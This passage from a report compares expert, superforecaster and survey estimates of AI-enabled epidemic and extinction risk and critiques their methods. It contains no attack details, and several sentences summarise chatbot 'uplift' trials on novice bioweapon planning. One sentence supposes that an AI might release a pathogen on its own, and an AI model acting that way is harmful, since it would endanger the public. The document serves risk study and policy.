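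The differences between sectors are more informative than the totals, since the same rule applied to everyone. In industry, 23% of people called current screening inadequate, compared with 59% of everyone else. The industry group included companies that make DNA or sell screening tools. They know the tools better than anyone and have the most to lose if customers or regulators think the tools don't work, and the interviews cannot show whether that knowledge or that interest explains their answers. Some screening companies acknowledged a risk from pathogens altered with AI but doubted that entirely new ones were close, much as the virologists had.

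The high figure for academia does not contradict Walsh and Gronvall's findings. The 41 academics included machine-learning researchers as well as microbiologists and virologists, and some worked at national laboratories. The paper gives no separate figures for biologists.

Several statements in the text do not match the counts. Zhang and colleagues write that support for functional screening was especially strong in government and industry, but those two sectors had the lowest shares of support. They also write that 91.8% of the people who emphasised AI misuse thought current screening inadequate, but the real share is 57% (56 of 99). The 91.8% appears to be the share of people who criticised screening who also emphasised misuse (56 of 61).

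Critics of screening brought up misuse more often than other interviewees (92% against 62%). The paper treats this kind of overlap between themes as a sign that people's views fit together. But talkative interviewees are more likely to comment substantively on every theme, so some overlap would appear even if their opinions were unrelated.

### Why a share of concerned people is not a probability

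Even a perfect measure of concern would not show how likely an epidemic is, because people differ in how much risk they think is worth worrying about.

In this invented example, all four members of each panel agree on the yearly chance of an epidemic but become concerned at different levels.

| Panel | Every member's estimate | Level at which each member becomes concerned | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
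| Easily worried | 0.01% | 0.001%, 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.1% | 75% |
| Hard to worry | 5% | 1%, 1%, 2%, 10% | 75% |

A survey of concern would give the same result for both panels, even though one thinks an epidemic is 500 times as likely as the other does. The easily worried panel is being rational, because a 0.01% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, and someone whose job is to prevent epidemics may well be concerned about that.

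For the same reason, the 76% does not conflict with the low figures from the forecasting studies. All 46 of the institute's experts could have been concerned about AI while giving a median baseline forecast of 0.3%. Concern can also spread without anyone raising their estimate, for instance if more people hear about the subject. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees were discussing misuse in general, with no date or minimum death toll, so they did not define an event that could be given a probability.

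In the replies to 80,000 Hours, the expert who found ChatGPT uninteresting said that it had not changed their priorities at all. Another also reported no significant change, but their reason was that AI had made their existing work more urgent. A survey that asked only whether AI had changed people's priorities would have counted these two answers as the same.

The share of respondents who say yes would be much more useful with a small change to the question. Researchers could ask whether the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 is above 1%. If 76% of respondents said yes, their median estimate would be above 1%. Repeating the question at 0.1% and 0.01% would give a rough idea of how far people disagree. The answers would be less considered than those from a full elicitation, but they would take a few minutes instead of the 5 to 15 hours the institute asked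 for, and many more working biologists might reply.

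## Why experts, forecasters and scientists answer differently

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median biosecurity expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later asked similar groups about the chance of an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, the groups gave about the same answer. A good explanation of why groups differ on some questions has to account for both results.

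### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. The other 80 were experts on various threats to humanity. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, only 14 of them specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students.

For most questions, participants made forecasts alone, wrote down their reasons and then argued in teams. For catastrophe and extinction caused by pathogens, the organisers asked only for numerical forecasts, in one survey before the tournament and another after it. They feared that participants explaining how a pathogen might kill billions would come up with ideas an attacker could use. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

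In the second survey, the experts' median estimates for engineered pathogens were 3% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction, compared with 0.8% and 0.01% for the superforecasters. The groups were closer on natural pathogens, with the superforecasters giving a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe (1%) than the experts (0.85%).

The precaution was sensible, but because of it nobody recorded why the two groups' extinction forecasts differed by a factor of a hundred. The gap had widened since the first survey because the superforecasters had cut their forecast of extinction from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten, while the experts had raised theirs slightly. People dropping out does not explain these changes, which also appear among those who completed both surveys.

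The organisers had kept extinction out of the debate, so this was a weak test of whether argument can bring the groups closer to agreement. But *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports minimal convergence across the whole tournament. Forecasts did converge in the later study by Parry and colleagues, where respondents saw a laboratory result as well as one another's forecasts.

The experts' 1% in this comparison is the median of only seven answers, because the other seven of the 14 experts did not complete the second survey. It could easily have been much higher or lower if two or three of those who dropped out had answered in place of those who stayed.

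### Later studies by group

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth round, from May and June 2026. The table shows median answers to one question from that round alongside medians from the earlier studies.

| Study | Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
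|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10.25% | 4% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Number of biological attacks that each kill more than 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0 | 0.19 |
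| Walsh and Gronvall, 2024 | Benefits and risks of AI in virology, discussed in interviews | Virologists gave no probabilities | Not interviewed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% (biosecurity and biology) | Similar |
| Parry and colleagues, 2025 | Share of beginners who finish three laboratory tasks with AI models | 40% (virologists); biosecurity experts between 16% and 40% | 16% |
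| LEAP, 2026 | AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% (AI experts) | 70% |

In the tournament, the gap between experts and superforecasters grew with the size of the disaster. The experts' median forecast was about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, nearly four times for one that kills at least 10%, and 100 times for extinction.

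Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction from an engineered pathogen by its median for catastrophe gives the implied chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction. That chance is about one in three for the experts and about one in 80 for the superforecasters. These ratios are only approximate because the two medians may belong to different people. But the groups seem to disagree much more about whether a terrible pandemic could kill almost everyone than about whether one will happen.

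Experts also give higher estimates than superforecasters when the risks from all causes are combined. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median estimates of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters on catastrophe by 2100, and 6% and 1% on extinction. The gap between the groups is therefore unlikely to come only from disagreement about pathogens.

The gap closes or even reverses for smaller events. The reversal on attacks that kill more than 100,000 people may be an artefact, because the question asked for a number of attacks, and someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of one attack might reasonably write "zero" as the most likely number. The LEAP result is firmer, but it mostly concerns other dangers. Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate weaponisation of AI lower, alongside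 transport accidents. The public's median was only 35%.

A survey's definitions can affect its results more than the choice of group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the others' answers. The study asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

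Both studies surveyed AI experts about roughly the same years. But LEAP counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than 10% of humanity, whereas the Delphi study also counted financial losses above $100 billion, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) explains. A severe cyberattack could meet the Delphi threshold without killing anyone. The Delphi study also grouped weapons with cyberattacks and mass harm, so it gives no separate figure for biology.

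### How far each group departs from history

Forecasters often start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. No pathogen has ever wiped out humanity, so superforecasters who stay close to the base rate would give extinction a very low probability.

The tournament's written reasons support only part of this account. For natural pathogens, teams most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for an outbreak that kills more than 1% of humanity, which several teams extrapolated to a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The final medians were far lower, at 8.14% for the experts and 3.63% for the superforecasters. Participants most often justified going below the historical rate by citing better medicine and technology. The superforecasters moved further from that rate than the experts did, so relying more on past frequencies does not by itself explain their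 lower forecast.

Forecasters have hardly any history of deliberate attacks to work from. Most participants counted only attacks that had killed the specified number of people, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions. They then had to decide how far above zero to go. Teams disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and whether anyone who had one would use it, and past frequencies cannot settle either question. Many saw little value in a weapon that nobody can aim, while some thought that a state without nuclear weapons might want such a weapon as a deterrent.

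### Who ends up in each group

People who worry about engineered pandemics are more likely to make a career of preventing them and to join a tournament about human extinction. The tournament's organisers recruited some of their experts through groups that work on existential risk and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Williams and the institute, who co-wrote the summary of the biological results, told a reader they would expect these experts to be more concerned than attendees at a typical global health security conference.

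The 2025 survey recruited more widely and found little difference between experts and superforecasters, which is consistent with recruitment having caused the earlier gap. But the institute had also changed the event being forecast from the death of much of humanity to an epidemic, and the date from 2100 to 2028, so the two studies cannot show how much recruitment mattered.

General alarm also doesn't explain the experts' answers about natural pathogens well, because their estimate for a catastrophe was slightly lower than the superforecasters'. If concern biased the experts, it was concern about engineered pathogens in particular. Some may have become concerned partly because of what they learned in their work.

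Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title mostly on short-run questions, and dramatic events seldom happen in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Someone who habitually expects little to happen would do well on such questions but could still underestimate the risk of a rare disaster.

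Other generalists have given higher estimates. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 0.17% chance that the human population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. The superforecasters' combined estimate for extinction from natural and engineered pathogens was 0.012%. The Metaculus question covered a broader event, which probably explains some of the difference.

### Experience in the laboratory

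We might expect people who have done difficult laboratory work to think that few attackers could manage it. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* provides some support for this. She interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of hands-on experience and concluded that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term.

Yet the virologists who forecast Active Site's trial overestimated the beginners more than any other group. They may have forgotten how hard routine steps are for someone who has never done them. A scientist can know that a whole project is difficult and still underestimate how many beginners will fail at its simpler parts, so laboratory experience could raise or lower a forecast, depending on the question.

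### Knowledge of AI models

Superforecasters may also give low figures because they underestimate AI progress. The tournament asked when AI would reach certain scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to what happened, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. For the gold medal, superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%; AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

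However, those experts specialised in AI, and there is less evidence that biosecurity experts know more about AI models than superforecasters do. Both groups in the 2025 survey underestimated AI's progress in virology, but knowing AI's test scores would not necessarily have improved anyone's forecast of the laboratory trial.

Familiarity with chatbots is an especially weak explanation for the gap on extinction, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released. The institute suggests that some experts might still have counted the risk of an AI releasing a pathogen on its own, which the tournament's more specific questions did not cover.

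### Virologists who doubted AI and virologists who expected success

Two groups of virologists appear to have given opposite answers. Virologists interviewed by Walsh and Gronvall doubted that general-purpose models could help a beginner write a detailed experimental plan, while those surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 40% of beginners with models would finish the laboratory tasks, the highest figure of any group.

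The interviewees and survey respondents were different people, and both groups were small. More than a year also passed between the last interview and the survey, and AI models improved a great deal in that time.

The two groups also answered different questions. The interviewees judged what a model could do, while the forecasters predicted how well beginners would do in a stocked laboratory where they could also search the web and watch videos.

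Baselines explain much of the remaining difference. The surveyed virologists expected 40% of beginners to succeed with models and 30% to succeed without them, so most of the 40% reflects confidence in beginners and the internet. A virologist could believe, without contradiction, that models add little and that 40% of the people using them will succeed.

Still, the surveyed virologists' medians imply that models would help about one in seven of the beginners who would otherwise fail to succeed, compared with about one in twelve for the superforecasters. The virologists' view may differ from what the interviewees believed a year earlier, but the interviews produced no number for comparison.

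The 30% is harder to reconcile with the view that a lack of practical skill keeps most people from making a dangerous virus. The trial was easier than a real attempt, but most of the 77 respondents thought that success at its tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make a complete influenza virus. Interviewing the 17 virologists would be an easy way to learn their reasons.

### Whose answers should count for more

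Anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how much weight to give each group. The argument for favouring people with a record of accuracy is that their past forecasts have proved right, which a job title doesn't establish. The laboratory trial somewhat supports this argument, because the superforecasters' median forecasts came closest to the result.

The tournament supports it much less. On the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

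Accurate and inaccurate people gave similar answers, so giving accurate forecasters more weight would hardly change the estimate. Giving more weight to everyone with the title of superforecaster would lower the extinction estimate a great deal, but the tournament's scores so far are no reason to do that.

Subject knowledge is most likely to help when there are no comparable past events to forecast from. A forecaster then has to reason about how an attack might work, and someone who knows no biology cannot easily tell a feasible route from an impossible one. The experts also forecast AI progress better, which suggests that knowing a fast-changing field can help.

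A forecast of an AI-enabled epidemic draws on several fields. A virologist has no special insight into terrorists' motives or the pace of AI development. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a shortage of people with expertise in both AI development and the area at risk. Participants noted that some generalists can compete with specialists on certain estimates. The report leaves open whether superforecasters can judge how much a model would help with a specific step in a cyberattack. Their record on the equivalent question in biology is limited to one laboratory trial.

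AI models' forecasts may now deserve extra weight too. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models on the institute's dashboard was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the figure from LEAP's experts. The four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Anyone who trusts superforecasters because of their scores has the same reason to trust these models, but in both cases the scores may not carry over to rare events decades away.

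Combining many people's answers may improve accuracy more than choosing among groups. In the tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a difference more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. However, a median cannot correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and most participants underestimated AI progress.

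Pooling the forecasts doesn't settle the disagreement about extinction either. The final survey included 73 superforecasters and seven biosecurity experts, so a median of everyone would largely reflect the superforecasters' view. If the two groups' medians are given equal weight, their ordinary average is 0.5%, while their geometric mean, which is less affected by the larger figure, is 0.1%.

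## Weaknesses shared by these studies

All the groups probably share some errors, because the same few researchers designed most of the forecasting studies and nearly all the respondents had to judge very small probabilities.

### Who answers and who asks

Only about 3% of the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute invited finished its survey. If sceptics were the most likely to decline, its forecasts are too high. But some of the missing people, such as officials who cannot take part because they know secrets about weapons programmes, might have given high answers. The direction of any bias is less clear in Walsh and Gronvall's interviews with virologists, because most of those they approached never replied, and those who agreed to talk were mostly sceptical about AI.

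The trial survey by Parry and colleagues shows how much people who didn't take part could have changed the result. The median of its 77 first-round outbreak forecasts was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%. If another 38 people had taken part and all thought an outbreak almost impossible, the median would have dropped to 0.005%, a sixtieth of the published figure. If those 38 had all been very worried, it would have risen to 1%, a little over three times the published figure. Researchers could test for this bias by asking everyone who declines to take part a single question, such as whether the chance of an outbreak is above 0.1%.

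Nearly all the evidence about practicing life scientists comes from the United States, which could bias answers in either direction. For example, an American biologist may know little about how DNA suppliers in Asia check their customers, and could overrate or underrate those checks.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that panels include bioweapons specialists, who can judge whether an attack scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence, who know how well each barrier is likely to hold. The studies with larger panels recruited people for their knowledge of biosecurity or laboratory biology, or for their forecasting record. Few of these panelists may have known much about the kind of person who would attempt an attack.

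The researchers are a small circle too, as the Forecasting Research Institute's list of authors and Righetti's acknowledgements show.

| Researcher | Part in these studies |
|---|---|
| Bridget Williams | Co-wrote the summary of the 2022 tournament's biological results, the institute's 2025 survey and the report on forecasts of the laboratory trial; helped to run the survey of Righetti's reviewers |
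| Luca Righetti | Wrote the risk model that those reviewers assessed; co-wrote the 2025 survey and the laboratory trial |
| Seth Donoughe and Jon Sanders | Co-wrote the VCT and the 2025 survey that used it as a threshold |
| Emily Soice | Led a 2023 exercise in which students used chatbots to plan an attack; co-wrote the 2025 survey |

This overlap does not clearly bias the forecasts upward or downward, but it makes agreement between two studies weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. The same people also choose the questions. All thirteen of the institute's capability scenarios describe something AI might do that could help an attacker, whereas a sceptic might have added one in which AI mostly speeds up work on vaccines. Superforecasters are also scarce, so some may have served on more than one panel.

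The overlap is not evidence of bias. Righetti helped run the trial in which language models gave beginners no statistically significant advantage, a result that was inconvenient for people who had warned about the models. One remedy for the overlap is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute has used this method on other subjects.

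Some researchers hope to make up for the shortage of willing experts by using AI models to simulate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes using a panel of simulated experts alongside a human one. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were keen to test the method but worried that it is new and lacks evidence. The workshop report cites one study in which models gave coherent and plausible estimates of hacking risks, and another in which their estimates were unreliable in some respects. Simulated experts may also reproduce the selection bias, because models learn from published writing, and people who think a danger is imaginary seldom write about it.

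### Judging very small probabilities

Few people ever need to distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it.

People can neglect unlikely risks when buying insurance. According to *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), demand for cover against rare disasters is low even when the cover costs less than the expected loss. People in an elicitation may instead spend hours thinking about a single unlikely event, so their forecasts are more likely to be too high than too low.

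Someone who ought to answer 0.01% can be too high by many percentage points but too low by only a hundredth of a point. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites this asymmetry as one reason people tend to overestimate rare events, and notes that the bias can survive when researchers combine many answers. Members of the public also gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when a survey used odds instead of percentages, though an institute employee, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less.

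Such estimates appear unstable. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median estimates of extinction risk from *natural* pathogens fell by about a factor of ten, among both superforecasters and biosecurity experts, between the opening and closing surveys of the 2022 tournament. Little about natural pathogens changed in those few months to justify this, although half the experts had dropped out by the second survey.

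Very low forecasts can also be too low. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument implies a risk of 0.001% but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.011%, eleven times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who answers 0.005% must be more than 99.5% sure that the true figure is not 1%.

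Practised forecasters may do better than most people. In research on geopolitical forecasts described by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, precise answers improved accuracy most when the probabilities were very small. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who co-wrote the research, gave 5% versus 2% as an example of a difference that matters for policy. But 2% is 400 times the lower quartile in the trial survey, and geopolitical forecasters can learn from seeing many of their questions resolved.

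Forecasters of epidemics get almost no such feedback. If the yearly chance stayed constant, it would take more than 2,500 years without an epidemic to favour a chance of one in 10,000 over one in 1,000 by ten to one. Favouring the institute's 0.3% over its 1.5% by the same odds would take about 190 years. A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence than a year without one, favouring 1.5% by five to one.

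This helps explain why informed people can disagree so widely without anyone being proved wrong. The quartiles in the trial survey differ 200-fold, from one outbreak in 20,000 years to one in a century. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, the average would be 5 deaths a year at the lower quartile and 1,000 at the upper.

Respondents disagree so much that the choice of average can affect the result more than their knowledge does. If five forecasters answer 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.2%.

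A study that reports only the median forecast could understate the danger. Suppose five forecasters are equally likely to be right, and one puts the risk at 10% while the other four put it much lower. A government working out expected deaths should use the mean, and the 10% forecast contributes more to the mean than the other four combined. But the mean can overstate the danger, because people tend to overestimate probabilities near zero, and those overestimates affect the mean more than the median.

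Researchers have several ideas for getting better answers:

- **Asking for a range first.** *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts the IDEA procedure's questions for this purpose, to reduce overconfidence.
- **Splitting the risk into steps.** Righetti multiplied estimates such as how many people have the skill to make a virus and how many of them would try. Most people find "one in five" easier to judge than "one in 700", but the errors multiply too. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.
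- **Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other.** *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. Organisers can score the answers at once instead of waiting for a disaster. However, forecasters who all make the same mistake would score well.

It is not known how much methods for improving forecasts help with rare disasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, and his co-authors concede that it is unclear how far their training methods can improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025 that it was working on better methods for low-probability forecasts.

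### Outcomes that do not match

The institute's 2025 survey and the trial survey covered different events, so their shared median of 0.3% for 2028 does not mean that they agree. Righetti asked about a third event.

| Study | Harm that counts | Cause that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 100,000 deaths | Any human cause |
| Parry and colleagues | At least 100,000 deaths, or $1 trillion in damage | Any human cause, with accidents explicitly included |
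| Righetti | More than 10,000 deaths within three years | A deliberate attack by one to five people who are not acting for a state or terrorist organisation |

Two forecasters could both answer 0.3% and still disagree about almost everything, as in this invented example.

| Part of the risk | Forecaster answering the institute | Forecaster answering Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills more than 100,000 people | 0.2% | 0.05% |
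| Accident that kills more than 100,000 people | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Outbreak with fewer deaths but $1 trillion in damage | Does not count | 0.15% |
| Total | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The first forecaster thinks a major attack is four times as likely as the second does. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing attacks would need to know about this difference, but the totals don't show it.

Differing definitions can also make conflicts between estimates harder to notice. Righetti estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group, without more capable AI, and the reviewers' median was 0.1%. Righetti's figure is half of the institute's 0.3% for all human causes. Righetti's lower threshold for deaths probably explains little of why the share is so large, because the estimated range of deaths from such an epidemic starts at 100,000. If both figures are right,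 accidents, governments and organised groups together add no more risk than lone attackers, whom Righetti considers among the least able to succeed today. It seems more likely that one of the figures is wrong, though both are uncertain enough that the two sets of respondents may not disagree.

The tournament's superforecasters expected non-state actors to carry out 0.038 attacks with at least 100,000 deaths each by 2050, or about 0.14% a year. That is almost the same as Righetti's figure, but the match is again a coincidence, because the tournament's figure covers large terrorist organisations as well as lone attackers.

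Mismatched definitions don't bias any single study, but they mislead readers who compare studies, because they can make differences between estimates look larger or smaller than they are. Future surveys could repeat one question from an earlier survey word for word, or ask respondents to divide their total estimate among accidents, lone attackers, organised groups and states.

### Reasons that stay secret

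Forecasters of epidemics have to be careful about publishing their reasoning, and the 2022 tournament collected no written reasons for its most serious biological questions.

Forecasts could be too low because a participant who knows of a feasible route to disaster may stay silent, while one who thinks attackers lack motive can say so freely. A group that discusses the question will then hear more of the reassuring arguments than the worrying ones. Readers may also overestimate the risk if they assume that an expert's high figure rests on secret knowledge when it is a guess.

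Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the experts' 1% estimate for extinction from an engineered pathogen depends on a misunderstanding of how diseases spread, an epidemiologist outside the tournament cannot point it out.

Researchers can publish a lot without describing dangerous biology. Righetti released the numbers for each step of the model, along with an online version in which readers can change them. Readers can see that the evidence is strongest on how many people have the relevant training and how deadly epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether their pathogen would work. Some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, but a step-by-step model at least shows where they disagree.

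*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) raised a related problem, since announcing that chatbots help beginners could attract people who want to misuse them. Its authors published the result because hiding it would have slowed work on safeguards. When arguments are too dangerous to print, a vetted panel could read them in full and publish only how many it found convincing and which stage of an attack they concerned.

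### Answers that go out of date

Findings about what AI can do go out of date fastest, whether they come from interviews, forecasts or a laboratory trial. Older ones usually understate the capabilities of current models.

Baseline forecasts for 2028 stay current a little longer, but they include respondents' guesses about AI progress and policy. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes it as a limitation of the tournament that participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. A new law on DNA orders can make such a forecast obsolete even if AI does not advance. Conditional forecasts stay current longer still because their assumption is explicit, but a capability that arrives early differs slightly from the one respondents had in mind.

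Estimates that have little to do with AI should stay valid longest. How often people want to cause mass death and how many people an epidemic kills once it spreads are unlikely to change much from one AI model to the next. A reader can keep those estimates in Righetti's model and replace only the ones that advances in AI have made outdated.

### The objection that the evidence was immature

A more basic criticism is that the respondents had very little evidence on which to base their answers. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on two ways AI might lead to harm. A chatbot could give an attacker information and help with planning, or specialised biological design tools could help someone create a more dangerous agent. They conclude that the research was often speculative, used immature methods, and did not support popular fears about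 current models.

For chatbots, they found four exercises.

| Run by | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100, half with doctorates in biology | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
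| Anthropic, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | "Minor uplift", with unclear significance |

The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on three of the four studies. All four tested information and planning, which are early stages in what Peppin and colleagues call the biorisk chain. An attacker must also obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent, and no study had linked a chatbot's information to success at those later stages. Design tools had their own limits, including scarce data and the need for skilled users.

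The institute surveyed its experts between December 2024 and February 2025, when this was most of the public evidence. If Peppin and colleagues are right, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% came from people extrapolating from a handful of planning exercises and their own general knowledge. The forecasts would then be based on little evidence, though not necessarily too high.

The review infers from the lack of a statistically significant difference that chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk, but small exercises can easily miss a real effect. Employees of Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models and would bear some of the cost of stricter rules, co-wrote it. The review also cites estimates, partly from earlier work by Righetti, that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials needed. Righetti's 2025 report puts the number who could engineer a virus at 89,000,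 with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, so the lower figure was a weak basis for reassurance.

By the final version, published in June 2025, Peppin and colleagues had added that OpenAI considered its "deep research" system able to help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. They still concluded that harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate one, and warned that dismissing that risk would be irresponsible.

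Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. The review is now out of date on information, because it is no longer plausible that chatbots offer little more than a search engine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that people with limited training performed at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks when models helped them. Models have also far outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

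The review has held up better on the step from information to laboratory work. Active Site ran the kind of trial the review had called for and found that the models of 2025 gave beginners no clear advantage, though later models might. The other steps in the chain are still unmeasured, and many will remain so because no one can ethically run a trial that involves releasing a pathogen.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

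Developers and governments cannot wait for a complete set of experiments. A company with a new model has to release it, restrict it or hold it back, and each choice depends on a judgment about the risk. Peppin and colleagues describe the danger as a future one, which is itself a forecast, but they give no number that anyone could check.

Advocates of extreme caution also rely on forecasts. Some argue that if people cannot tell one tiny probability from another, society should avoid any chance of catastrophe. *False Dichotomy Alert* replies that this still requires unstated judgements about probability. No government can guard against every conceivable disaster, so even the most cautious one has to decide which disasters are likely enough to spend money on.

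Users of the forecasts sometimes claim more than this argument supports. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers, treats the tournament's results as "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. It also acknowledges that they may be wrong and that experts and superforecasters disagree substantially. The best available estimate can still be poor, and any error in one group's median carries over to an analysis that uses only that median.

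A safer approach is to check whether a decision would be the same under either forecast. If each outbreak kills 100,000 people, a government values preventing a death at $10 million, and a safeguard would halve the risk, then the safeguard is worth $25 million a year at the trial survey's lower quartile (0.005%) and $5 billion a year at its upper quartile (1%). Both forecasters should therefore support a safeguard that costs $10 million a year, and the government does not need to know who is right. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worth buying only if the government believes the higher forecast.
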